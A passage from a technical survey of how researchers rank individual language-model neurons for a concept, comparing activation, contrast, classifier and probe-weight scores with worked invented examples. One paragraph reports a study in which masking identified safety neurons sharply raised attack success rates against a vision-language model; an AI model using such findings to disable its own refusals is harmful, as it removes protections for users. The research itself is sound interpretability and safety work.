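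If a researcher averages activations over all tokens of a text, one spike can decide the ranking. A value of 400 on the first token adds 8 to a coordinate's average over 50 tokens and 16 to its average over 25. The coordinate would therefore score higher for sports than for science if the sports articles were shorter. Leaving out the first token removes most of this effect, but other tokens, such as punctuation marks, can also spike.

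Reading a late layer is less reliable. In Llama 2 7B, the block that cancels the spikes is in the penultimate layer, but in Llama 3 8B it is in the last, so the penultimate layer's output still contains them. Sun and colleagues also showed that changes to the architecture can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, so their size doesn't prove that they are necessary to the model.

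### Standardising before averaging

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate, which made cosine similarities agree better with human judgements of word similarity. Standardising only partly corrects a saliency ranking if the absolute value is still taken before averaging. With all three topics as the reference set, the mean absolute standardised activations on sports are 1.33 for D, 1.00 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.38 for C. A no longer ranks first, but it still ranks above B, which does respond to sports.

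This happens because ordinary fluctuations don't average to zero once their signs are removed. A neuron with normally distributed activations gets a score of about 0.8 even if the concept does not affect it. Averaging the standardised values first and then taking the absolute value reduces A's score to 0.03, but this turns the score into a comparison between the concept and the reference set. Deleting known outlier dimensions from the list is simpler and keeps the original score, but it leaves in less extreme neurons with the same problem.

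### The case for the score

Computing mean absolute activation takes only one pass of the model over the examples and one running total per neuron. It needs no trained classifier and no negative examples.

The strongest argument for this ranking is that it finds neurons whose removal changes the output. Zeroing a hidden-state neuron changes the layer's output by the absolute value of that neuron's activation. If k neurons are zeroed and the absolute changes are added up, no other set of k neurons gives a larger total than the top k of this ranking, on average over the concept's examples. This guarantee does not extend to reading a concept from activations. Haider and colleagues chose the score because zeroing its top neurons suppressed the target concept more than zeroing the top neurons of the probe-weight or Probeless rankings.

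Zeroing favours neurons with large activations, whether or not they carry the concept. Zeroing A moves the layer's output by about 10 on every topic. Replacing A with its mean over all topics would move the output by about 2 and remove almost no information about the topic. The score is therefore good for finding neurons with a large effect, but not for showing that the effect is specific to one concept.

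### Activation times output-weight norm

A common variant for MLP neurons ranks them by the length of the vector each one writes to the residual stream, which is its absolute activation times the length of its output vector. A neuron with an activation of 10 and an output vector of length 0.1 writes a vector of length 1. Another with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 3 writes a vector of length 6, so it ranks higher despite its smaller activation. In gated MLPs, this product also cancels the arbitrary scale factor.

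*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* uses this variant to look for neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests. If ā is a neuron's mean activation over a dataset, its score is

I = ‖ā w‖ = |ā| ‖w‖

The method then divides each score by the layer's total, which leaves the order within the layer unchanged. Because ā is a signed mean, a neuron whose activation is 3 half the time and −3 the other half scores zero, however large its output. Replacing |ā| with the mean absolute activation avoids this cancellation and gives the average length of the neuron's output vector.

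The output norm measures how much a neuron writes, but not whether later layers use what it writes. It also doesn't compare the concept with other concepts. Mao and colleagues found that in the layer of Llama 3.2 1B that creates the massive activations, a single MLP neuron, number 1417, writes nearly all of them. This neuron could rank high on any collection of texts that produces massive activations.

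The safety study handles this by also ranking neurons on benign inputs. It takes the top 3% of neurons in each layer on harmful requests and removes those also in the top 3% on benign inputs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the remaining neurons raised the success rate of text-based attacks from 19.57% to 58.44%, a much larger increase than masking random neurons caused. The score on a multilingual mathematics test was 69.2 in both cases. These results are good evidence for the whole procedure, but they don't show how much the output norm contributes.

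The result of subtracting one top-k set from another also depends on k. In the invented example, the top two neurons are A and B for sports, and A and C for business, so subtracting the business set from the sports set leaves B. The top three are A, B and D for sports, and A, C and B for business, so the same subtraction leaves only D.

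## Ranking by contrast between examples with and without the concept

Neuron A comes first in a ranking by mean absolute activation because the formula leaves out every example without the concept. Subtracting the neuron's mean activation on those examples cancels an activation that is large but constant. Antverg and Belinkov named the best-known score of this kind Probeless because it needs no probe. Later papers use the name for other formulas, which can rank different neurons first.

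### Differences over all pairs of labels

Antverg and Belinkov rank neurons for an attribute, such as tense or number, that has a set of labels, such as singular and plural. For each label z they average the layer's activation vectors over all words with that label. This gives a mean vector q(z), with one entry per neuron. The score of neuron j is

r_j = Σ |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|, summed over all pairs of labels z and z′

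Words without the attribute play no part. Computing the score takes one running total per neuron and label, followed by a sort.

With two labels there is only one pair, so the score is the absolute difference between the two means. The invented example has three labels, so neuron C scores |0 − 3| + |0 − (−3)| + |3 − (−3)| = 12. B scores 4, D scores 3 and A scores 0.2, so A drops to last place, as it should.

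It is reasonable for C to rank first for the attribute "topic", but its rank is weak evidence that it is a sports neuron, because the largest part of its score comes from the difference between business and science. The formula has no target concept and produces one ranking for the whole attribute, so someone looking for business neurons would get the same list.

The sum also favours neurons that divide the labels into groups of similar size. When a neuron's K label means are in order, the gap between the i-th and the next counts i(K − i) times, once for each pair of labels it separates. With ten topics, a neuron that separates one topic from the other nine by a gap of 1 scores 9, while a neuron that separates five topics from the other five by the same gap scores 25. A neuron specialised for one topic can therefore rank well below one that divides the topics into two large groups.

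Antverg and Belinkov found that the rankings carry over between languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, compared with the 13 expected by chance. Part of this agreement may come from neurons whose activations vary widely in every language, since the score is in raw units.

### One concept against the rest

To get a ranking for a single concept, Fan and colleagues subtract the mean over all other words, μ(rest), from the mean over the concept's words:

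R = μ(concept) − μ(rest)

The formula keeps the sign, so a neuron ranks high only if its activation rises when the concept is present. A second form takes the absolute value, which treats rises and falls alike.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, define a third, which sums the absolute differences between the concept's mean and the mean of each other label. In their experiments, each token is labeled as a location name or not, so the sum has one term and equals the absolute difference. With more labels, the sum and the absolute difference can disagree, as the invented example shows for sports.

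| Neuron | All pairs of topics | Sports against each other topic | Sports minus the rest | Absolute difference | Absolute difference divided by s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Three neurons rank first in at least one column. The pairwise sum finds neurons whose means vary most across topics. Comparing sports with each other topic finds neurons that distinguish sports from business, science or both, which is why C ranks first again. The signed difference finds neurons that are more active on sports than on other topics, and the absolute difference finds neurons whose mean differs in either direction. Dividing by s expresses that difference relative to the neuron's ordinary variation.

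The signed form ranks neurons that a concept suppresses at the bottom of the list. D drops on every sports article, yet it ranks below A, which barely changes. Reading both ends of the list catches such neurons. In models with SwiGLU, the sign of an MLP neuron is arbitrary, so flipping it could move the neuron from first place to last without changing the model's output. The signed form suits researchers who want neurons that fire on the concept, for instance to collect the texts that activate them most.

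### Dividing by the spread

Subtraction removes a neuron's constant level but leaves its scale. The outlier coordinate in XLNet has a mean of 180, so a shift of only 1% between sports and other topics would produce a difference of 1.8, more than twice the standard deviation of the model's other coordinates.

Sampling noise also tends to raise the scores of neurons with a wide spread. Suppose neuron A had the same true mean on two topics. With 100 articles per topic, its measured means would still differ by about 0.23 on average, more than the difference of 0.1 in the table. Because the differences are taken as absolute values, these errors add up instead of cancelling when summed over many pairs of labels.

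Dividing the difference by the spread within each topic addresses both problems and moves D to first place. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's d. The table in the section on scale used the standard deviation over all topics instead, which gave D −2.00. If a fraction p of the inputs has the concept, the difference in means is Δ, and the standard deviation within the two groups is w, then

total variance = w² + p(1 − p)Δ²

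Both divisors therefore rank the neurons in the same order by absolute value. But dividing by the total standard deviation never gives more than 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2.12 when a third of the inputs are about sports. D is already close to that maximum, so a neuron that separated sports inputs from the others even more cleanly would score only slightly higher.

Multiplying the total-variance version by √(p(1 − p)) gives the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activation and a label that is 1 for sports and 0 otherwise. The correlations are −0.94 for D, 0.69 for B, −0.02 for A and 0 for C. Ranking by absolute correlation is thus the same as ranking by the standardised difference. (Wilam's profile also divides by a standard deviation, but takes it from a separate set of ordinary code.)

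MeanSelect, a method proposed by Fan and colleagues, divides instead by the distance between the neuron's highest and lowest activation on the concept. In the invented example this distance is 2s, so D scores −3 and B scores 1. On real data this distance depends on only two tokens, so a single unusual one can halve a neuron's score.

### A neuron as a classifier

One can also treat each neuron as a ready-made classifier and measure how well its activation separates examples of the concept from the rest. Suppose two of six articles are about sports, and sorting all six by a neuron's activation, highest first, gives the order sports, other, sports, other, other, other. Three common scores assign different values to this order.

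Intersection over union (IoU) needs a threshold. It is the number of articles that are both above the threshold and about sports, divided by the number that are either or both. The score is 1/3 if only the top two articles are above the threshold, and 2/3 if the top three are.

Average precision needs no threshold. For each sports article in the list, we compute the fraction of articles up to and including that one that are about sports. Average precision is the mean of these fractions, which here are 1 and 2/3, giving 0.83.

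The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sports article has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other article, with ties counting half. The first sports article beats all four others and the second beats three, so the score is 7/8, or 0.875. The name refers to a curve that plots the share of sports articles above the threshold against the share of other articles above it, as the threshold falls. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, compute it from ranks. If R is the sum of the positive examples' ranks, counted from the lowest activation, and there are n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, then

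AUROC = (R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₀)

The sports articles have ranks 6 and 4, so R is 10 and the result is (10 − 3)/8, as before.

These scores depend on the exact order of activations, so a bell curve with standard deviation s is a better model for the four invented neurons here than two fixed values. This model gives the following scores for sports.

| Neuron | IoU, threshold 0 | IoU, threshold 3 | Average precision | AUROC |
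|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

#### Thresholds

Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 moves A ahead of B. Neuron A is above either threshold on almost every input, so its IoU equals the share of articles about sports. If a concept is frequent, such a neuron gets a fairly high score even if it doesn't distinguish inputs with the concept from those without it. Fan and colleagues suspect that IoU selects neurons of this kind, which would help explain why its lists are less similar to those of other methods.

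Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, took IoU from earlier work on image models and used it to find the concept that best describes a given neuron. Fan and colleagues reversed the procedure to rank neurons for a given concept. For image models, Mu and Andreas set each neuron's threshold so that the neuron was active on 0.5% of all pixels. For a language model (an LSTM followed by an MLP with ReLU), they counted any activation above zero and excluded neurons active on fewer than 5% of examples.

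A separate threshold for each neuron stops A from being active everywhere, but it also limits how high the scores can be. If a neuron is active on a fraction t of the inputs and the concept occurs in a fraction p, IoU cannot exceed the smaller fraction divided by the larger. A neuron active on 0.5% of inputs can score at most 0.025 for a concept that occurs in 20% of them, even if it is active only on inputs that contain the concept. Low scores are therefore common. In the image model, the best single concept for a neuron had an average IoU of 0.059.

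#### Concept frequency

Average precision depends on how common the concept is, but AUROC does not, because it compares one positive example with one negative. If sports articles made up 1% of the inputs instead of a third, B's AUROC would remain 0.92, but its average precision would drop from 0.87 to about 0.27. B would still usually rank a sports article above one on another topic, but most of the articles on which it is strongly active would not be about sports.

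A neuron unrelated to the concept has an average precision of about p, the share of examples that contain the concept, so a fixed threshold is stricter for some concepts than for others. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used average precision to look for "expert units" for 1,641 word meanings, such as "note" in the sense of a reminder. They took each unit's maximum activation over the sentence and collected 100 to 1,000 positive and up to 1,000 negative sentences per concept. With those limits, an uninformative unit could score anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91.

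Their results also show how much the choice of negatives matters. For most concepts, the negative sentences did not contain the word at all. In the large version of GPT-2, 202 of these 1,344 concepts had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997. For the other 297 concepts, the negatives contained the same word with a different meaning, and only 10 had a unit that reached even 0.985. A unit that separates sentences containing "note" from sentences without it may respond to the word and not to its meaning.

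#### Direction

D separates sports almost perfectly, but its AUROC is close to 0 because it activates less on sports. Vankadaru and colleagues therefore use the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This raises D to 1.00 and leaves B at 0.92, A at 0.51 and C at 0.50, the same order as the difference divided by s. The two orders should agree if activations are normally distributed with the same spread s in both groups. AUROC is then Φ(Δ/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it depends only on the ratio of the difference to the spread.

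*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, handles direction differently, using 1 − AUROC for neurons whose activations are mostly negative. This misses neurons whose activations are always positive but lower when the concept is present.

Average precision is harder to correct because its scale is asymmetric. For a concept with p = 1/3, a perfectly suppressed neuron scores 0.19, not far below the 0.33 of an uninformative one. To correct for this, one has to reverse the neuron's sign and recompute the score, which gives D 1.00. To find neurons specific to one language, Kojima and colleagues took the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 neurons by average precision, as described in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025). That paper argues that nothing determines how many to take from each end, and instead uses the correlation ratio, which measures how much of a neuron's variation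 lies between the labels, whatever the direction.

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) deliberately kept only the sparse autoencoder features that fired more often with the concept than without it, then ranked them by average precision.

AUROC and average precision both fail to identify neuron C, whether high or low activations are taken as the sign of sports, because its activations on sports lie between those on business and science. Labelling an article as sports whenever C's activation is between −1.5 and 1.5 flags a third of all articles, and 87% of those are about sports. When a threshold on B is used to flag a third of the articles, at most 78% of them are about sports. So C is the better neuron for recognising sports, even though its difference in means is 0. Comparing sports with each of the other topics separately would have identified it.

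### Which contrast to use

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for matching neurons with concepts. In one test they removed half of a concept's labels at random. A sound score should fall, because the remaining labels describe only part of what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on the 1% of inputs with the concept and 0 on all others. Removing half the labels lowers AUROC only from 1 to 0.9975 and the difference in means only from 1 to 0.995, but it lowers correlation to 0.71 and IoU to 0.5. AUROC (which they list as "inverse AUC") and the difference in means failed this test, while correlation and IoU passed both it and a second test that added wrong labels. Average precision, with activations as the classifier's output, was borderline.

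Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how consistently each score was higher for correct neuron-concept pairs than for incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of a maximum of 1, followed by IoU (0.81), AUROC (0.76), the difference in means (0.70) and average precision (0.69).

These tests partly concern a different task, choosing a concept for a neuron. A saliency ranking fixes the concept, so the concept's frequency is the same for every neuron and causes fewer problems. The problem in the first test also arises in rankings, when a neuron responds to verbs of any tense, but close negatives guard against it better than a change of score does. For a single concept, absolute correlation is a sensible default. It adjusts for each neuron's scale, treats increases and decreases in activation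 alike, and takes as little compute as Probeless, although it would still miss C.

### Personality traits in Llama 3

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used average precision to rank neurons for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They used the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait. They asked Llama 3 8B to name the trait each statement belongs to and recorded the MLP neurons' activations at the last token of the prompt, before the nonlinearity. A neuron ranked higher for a trait the better its activations placed that trait's 12 statements above the other 48.

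The top 1,000 neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. The top 10% of neurons for different traits overlapped far less than random sets would. Harada and Hamada interpret this as evidence that the model represents the traits with largely separate neurons.

Sixty statements are very few for a search over Llama 3 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons, some of which will separate 12 statements from the other 48 by luck. If all activations were random and independent, the best neuron would still have an AUROC of about 0.9, and a neuron would need about 0.77 to rank in the top 1,000. Chance can inflate average precision in the same way. Shuffling the trait labels and repeating the ranking would show how high the scores go by chance.

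The low overlap is also weaker evidence than it appears. With five equally common labels, a neuron's five AUROCs always average 0.5, because any comparison between two examples that raises one trait's AUROC lowers another's by the same amount. A neuron that ranks high for agreeableness therefore tends to rank low for the other four traits. For AUROC, this alone would reduce the overlap between top-10% sets of random neurons to about 0.4 times the usual chance level, and average precision should behave similarly.

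Harada and Hamada then set the top 30% of layer 16 neurons for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their activations on that trait's statements, and lowered the top 30% for the statement's true trait to a 1st-percentile value. After this change, a linear classifier applied to the model's hidden state chose the target trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits. Changing layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the model's own answers. When the top 30% of neurons across all layers were changed, the model named the target in at most about half of the cases, and it often answered "extraversion" when the target was a different trait.

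The experiment shows that these sets of neurons can shift what a classifier reads from the model much more easily than what the model writes. It is less informative about the ranking, because thirty percent of a layer is about 4,300 neurons, and it tested them on the same statements used to select them. A comparison with random sets of the same size would show how much the ranking contributed.

### Neurons scored one at a time

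All the scores in this section rate each neuron separately, so they cannot detect redundancy. Vankadaru and colleagues measured how much this matters. They labelled four language models' answers to medical questions as correct or hallucinated, ranked the MLP neurons of one layer in each model by AUROC in either direction, and trained a probe on the top k. The top neurons clearly outperformed random neurons only for k below about 50, and by about 300 there was no difference. In BioMistral-7B, a probe on 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.807, while the best probe had 0.808. The top-ranked neurons were individually good predictors, but hundreds of others carried much the same signal.

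The scores also cannot detect neurons that are useful only in combination, such as the on-off pair described earlier. A less contrived example would be a fifth neuron, E, that carries only noise, with a mean of 0 on every topic and the same random fluctuation as B on every input. No score in this section would rank E above an unrelated neuron. But B − E is exactly 2 on sports and 0 on everything else, so the two together identify sports without error. Probeless and probe-based rankings often agree on many neurons, but they would differ here because a linear probe trained on B and E can give E as large a weight as B, with the opposite sign.

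## Ranking by the weights of a probe

A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts the concept if the total is high enough. Training sets all the weights together, so the probe can use combinations such as B and E. A probe-weight ranking orders the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. A drawback of joint training is that a neuron's weight also depends on which other neurons the probe has, the scale of the activations, and the penalty that training puts on large weights.

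### From activations to weights

Most researchers use logistic regression as the probe. For a single concept, it estimates the probability that an input with activation vector h has the concept as

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w contains one weight per neuron and b is a constant. Training searches for the w and b with the lowest loss, which is the sum of −log P(correct label) over the training examples. An example whose correct label gets a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one whose correct label gets 10% adds 2.30.

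For the invented neurons, a related probe called a linear discriminant gives weights that one can compute by hand. It assumes that activations follow bell curves with the same spread whether or not the concept is present. If the neurons also fluctuate independently, the weight of neuron j is its difference in means, Δⱼ, divided by its variance:

wⱼ = Δⱼ / sⱼ²

For sports, the weights are −24 for D, 2 for B, −0.025 for A and 0 for C. A ranked first by activation size but ranks third here, because its high constant level changes only b. Dividing by s once measures the difference relative to the noise, and dividing by s again converts the activation to the same units.

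Because of that second division, the weight depends on the neuron's scale. If D's activations were ten times larger, as the symmetry of SwiGLU layers permits, its difference in means would be −15, its variance 6.25 and its weight −2.4, but the probe would make the same predictions. If they were more than 12 times larger, D would rank below B.

Standardising the activations before training removes this dependence. It multiplies each weight by the neuron's standard deviation. When the standard deviation is computed over all three topics, the weights become −18 for D, 2.75 for B, −0.05 for A and 0 for C. Blicharz and Grunwald standardise every neuron this way, computing its mean and standard deviation from the training examples only.

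Logistic regression has another problem when there are many neurons. If some weighted sum separates the training examples perfectly, doubling all the weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so no finite weights are optimal. Blicharz and Grunwald train each probe on about 6,000 texts with 9,216 neurons. With more neurons than texts, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of the texts, including a random one. A penalty on large weights makes the optimal weights finite, but it also influences the ranking.

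### Penalties and correlated neurons

Fan and colleagues compare rankings from probes with three penalties, each of which training adds to the loss:

- L1, or lasso: λ₁ Σ |wⱼ|
- L2, or ridge: λ₂ Σ wⱼ²
- elastic net: λ₁ Σ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σ wⱼ²

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a neuron's weight stays at exactly zero unless changing it lowers the loss by more than λ₁ per unit of weight. The L2 penalty grows more slowly the closer a weight is to zero, so weights become small but rarely reach zero.

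All three penalties disadvantage neurons with small activations, because these neurons need large weights to affect the probe's output. On the raw activations, D's weight of −24 adds 24 to the L1 sum and 576 to the L2 sum, whereas B's weight adds 2 and 4. A penalised probe trained on raw activations may therefore use D less than it should, even though D is the better indicator of sports.

The penalties differ most in how they treat correlated neurons. Suppose the layer also contains B′, an exact copy of B. The probe's predictions depend only on the sum of the weights on B and B′, so every way of splitting a total weight of 2 between them gives the same loss before the penalty is added.

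| Weights of B and B′ | L1 sum | L2 sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The even split has the lowest L2 penalty, so an L2 probe gives both neurons a weight of 1. The L1 penalty is the same for all three splits, so the weights from an L1 probe depend on the training algorithm, such as its starting weights or the order in which it updates them. An elastic net gives equal weights for any λ₂ above zero, because its L1 part is the same for every split and its L2 part is lowest for the even one. Probeless gives both neurons the full score of 2.

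Splitting weight evenly among copies can push a signal that many neurons share far down the ranking. If the layer contained 100 copies of B, each would have a weight of about 0.02, which is less than A's 0.025. An L1 probe might instead put one copy near the top and give the other 99 a weight of zero. Neither ranking reflects how well a single copy indicates sports.

Real neurons are rarely exact copies. If two neurons both have B's means and spread, and their noise has correlation ρ, the discriminant gives each a weight of 2/(1 + ρ). This weight is 2 when the noise is independent and approaches 1 as the neurons become identical. Under L1, small chance differences in the sample can determine which of two near-copies receives the weight.

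Near-copies are especially likely when a single probe covers several layers, because the residual stream carries much of each layer's output into the next. The number of top neurons in each layer then depends partly on how the penalty divides weight between neighbouring layers. Blicharz and Grunwald found that 30 to 36% of the neurons their L1 probe reliably selected for text from instruction-tuned models were in BERT's last layer, compared with at most 14% for text from two base models. Because the penalty was the same for both kinds of text, the difference between them is more informative than either percentage.

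### Neurons that cancel noise

A neuron can also have a large weight without carrying any information about the concept. When neurons are correlated, the discriminant's formula becomes

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the vector of differences in means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each label. Take B together with neuron E, whose mean is 0 on every topic. If E's noise has the same variance as B's and a correlation of ρ with it, the weights are

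w_B = 2/(1 − ρ²) and w_E = −2ρ/(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5, the weights on B and E are 2.67 and −1.33. With ρ = 0.9, they are 10.5 and −9.5, so E ranks far above where B would rank by itself. The weight on E is correct, because subtracting E's activation removes much of B's noise. But E activates the same way on sports as on everything else, so the texts that activate it most would include no more sports articles than expected by chance.

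Listing each top neuron's difference in means next to its weight helps to identify such cases. For E, the difference is 0.

If all neurons had the same variance and were uncorrelated, the formula would make w proportional to Δ, and the probe would rank neurons exactly as Probeless does. Blicharz and Grunwald compared the two vectors on the 45 to 62 neurons that their L1 probe reliably selected for each text generator. The cosine between the weights and the differences in means was only 0.06 to 0.14, while two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value. So even among neurons that a probe has selected, the weights can be a very poor guide to the differences in means.

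### One ranking from several labels

For an attribute with many labels, such as part of speech, logistic regression learns a separate weight vector θₗ for each label l. The probability of label l is exp(θₗ · h) divided by the sum of exp(θₖ · h) over all labels k. Dalvi and colleagues turn these weights into a single ranking.

1. Run the network on labelled sentences and store the activations for every word.
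2. Train the probe with an elastic-net penalty.
3. For each label, sort the neurons by absolute weight.
4. Choose a small percentage p. For each label, take the top neurons whose absolute weights together make up p% of that label's total.
5. Append the neurons from step 4 that are not yet in the merged ranking.
6. Raise p and repeat steps 4 and 5 until p reaches 100.

The first three steps are enough to rank neurons for one label. A neuron ranks high in the merged ranking if it has a large share of the weight for at least one label.

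The invented example shows how merging can change the order. Adding the same number to all three of a neuron's weights leaves the probe's predictions unchanged, and a slight L2 penalty favours the version whose weights sum to zero. The discriminant's weights are then as follows.

| Neuron | Sports | Business | Science | Mean absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
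| B | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.89 |
| C | 0 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| D | −16 | 8 | 8 | 10.67 |

D has 92% of the total weight for sports and 69% for each of the other topics, so it enters the merged ranking first. C enters once p exceeds 69, B once p exceeds 92, and A last. In the ranking for sports alone, B comes second and C has no weight. As with the pairwise Probeless score, a ranking for the attribute "topic" is a poor substitute for a ranking for sports.

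Antverg and Belinkov objected that this procedure takes the same number of neurons from every label. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, the first ten places would go to five neurons from each, and three unimportant neurons would rank above five important ones. They ranked neurons by mean absolute weight instead and reported better results in early experiments. But their objection doesn't fit the procedure as Dalvi and colleagues describe it, because a label whose weight is concentrated on two neurons needs fewer neurons to reach any given percentage and so contributes fewer. The objection may apply to an implementation that takes a fixed number per label. Averaging also understates the importance of a neuron that matters for only one of 40 labels, because it divides that neuron's weight by 40.

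Dalvi and colleagues also used the weights to judge how widely the network spreads a property over its neurons, by counting the neurons that make up 25% of a label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen neurons, and months of the year only a couple. Nine of the ten words that most activated neuron 1925 of one translation model were month names, and the tenth was "presidential". But these counts depend on the penalty as well as on the network. The L2 part of the elastic net spreads weight over correlated neurons, so a signal with many near-copies will appear more distributed than it would under L1.

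The penalty strengths λ₁ and λ₂ were both set by hand to 0.00001 after a grid search on English parts of speech. The probe's accuracy was 94.0% without a penalty and 93.4% at this setting. Raising λ₁ alone to 0.001 reduced accuracy to 82.8%, while raising λ₂ alone to the same value left it at 93.7%. Accuracy barely changed over a wide range of weaker penalties, so it is little help in deciding which of those settings produces the best ranking.

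Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, kept the ranking procedure but automated the choice of penalties. For each pair of strengths, they train a probe and rank the neurons. They then measure the probe's accuracy twice more, once with only the top 20% of neurons and once with only the bottom 20%, setting all other activations to zero. The score of a pair is

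S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5(A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5(A_free − A_all)

where A_all is the accuracy of the penalised probe with all neurons, and A_free is that of a probe without a penalty. The first term rewards a large gap between the top and bottom neurons, and the second subtracts for accuracy lost to the penalty.

In practice the first term can outweigh the second. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90.2% with the top neurons and 16.9% with the bottom ones, so the first term is worth 36.7 points. The penalised probe reached 96.0% with all neurons, so the second term would subtract only 2 points even if the unpenalised probe were perfect. A penalty that concentrates the weights on fewer neurons tends to widen the accuracy gap between top and bottom neurons. The search may therefore favour concentrated rankings, which matters for conclusions about how few neurons a property needs. Durrani and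 colleagues report, for instance, that a probe retrained on 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons came within half a point of the accuracy with all neurons on parts of speech, while a more complex grammatical task needed 1,500.

### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid ranking by weights because weights are sensitive to correlation between neurons, to their variance and to the penalty. They rank neurons by how much each improves a probe's predictions when added to those already chosen. This would be slow with an ordinary probe, because choosing 50 of 768 neurons would mean training roughly 38,000 probes, one for every candidate at every step.

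Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each label v, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean vector μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label:

P(v | h) = P(h | v)P(v) / Σᵤ P(h | u)P(u)

where the sum runs over all labels u. To get the probe for a subset of neurons, one keeps the entries of μᵥ and the rows and columns of Σᵥ that belong to those neurons. The result is the Gaussian for that subset, without any retraining.

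The selection is greedy. It first picks the neuron with the highest log-likelihood, which is the sum of log P(correct label) over held-out examples. It then tries each remaining neuron together with the first, keeps the best, and so on. The order of selection is the ranking. An exact copy of a neuron already in the set adds no information, so there is no reason to pick it next. But once B is in the set, E can rank high because it improves the predictions by cancelling B's noise. Greedy selection can still miss pairs like the on-off neurons described earlier.

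With 768 neurons, each covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore combine the data with a prior distribution, which keeps the matrix usable even when a label has fewer examples than neurons.

The Gaussian probe has a separate covariance matrix for each label, so it can detect differences in variance as well as in means. It therefore finds neuron C informative about sports. C's variance is 1 on sports and 10 on business and science together, although its mean is 0 in both groups.

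Neuron C also shows what goes wrong when the Gaussian assumption fails. On business and science together, C's activations form two clusters, around 3 and −3, with very few values near 0. The probe fits a single bell curve to both topics, and that curve peaks at 0. As a result, the probe computes a 61% probability of sports for an activation of exactly 0, but the correct figure is 98% if the activations within each topic are normally distributed. The Gaussian probe's score can therefore understate how informative a neuron is.

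Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found such a case in the word vectors of fastText, an older system that assigns each word a fixed vector. Two dimensions were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese, but their joint distribution was not Gaussian, and the probe did not favour them. The poor fit also appears as the set of neurons grows. Adding a neuron can never reduce the true information about a label, but the probe's estimate of that information fell after a certain number of neurons. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirmed this weakness. Compared with that paper's own probes, which share one set of parameters across all subsets of neurons, the Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate on small subsets but fell far behind as subsets grew.

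In multilingual BERT, two neurons largely separated English past tense from present tense. On average across 36 languages and many grammatical attributes, about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough to capture most of the information the probe could extract. Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian ranking worked best for a classifier that used only a few neurons, while the linear probe's ranking was better for larger sets. They suggest that greedy selection examines a shrinking share of the possible sets as it proceeds, and that it misses informative neurons whose activations are not Gaussian.

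### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes to detect more than 100 properties of text, from verb tense to programming language, using the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They selected k neurons by several methods, trained a new logistic regression on only those neurons, and tested it on new examples.

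Three of the methods score neurons one at a time, using the difference in means, the F-statistic (which ranks neurons in the same order as absolute correlation when there are two labels) or mutual information (an estimate of how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label). A fourth selects the neurons with the largest weights in an L1 probe trained on many neurons. The fifth, optimal sparse probing, is the search for provably optimal sets mentioned earlier. Gurnee and colleagues limited this search to 50 candidate neurons and one minute, and it often ran out of time for larger k.

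The table gives the average F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that have the concept, and recall is the share of examples with the concept that the probe flags.

| Selection method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
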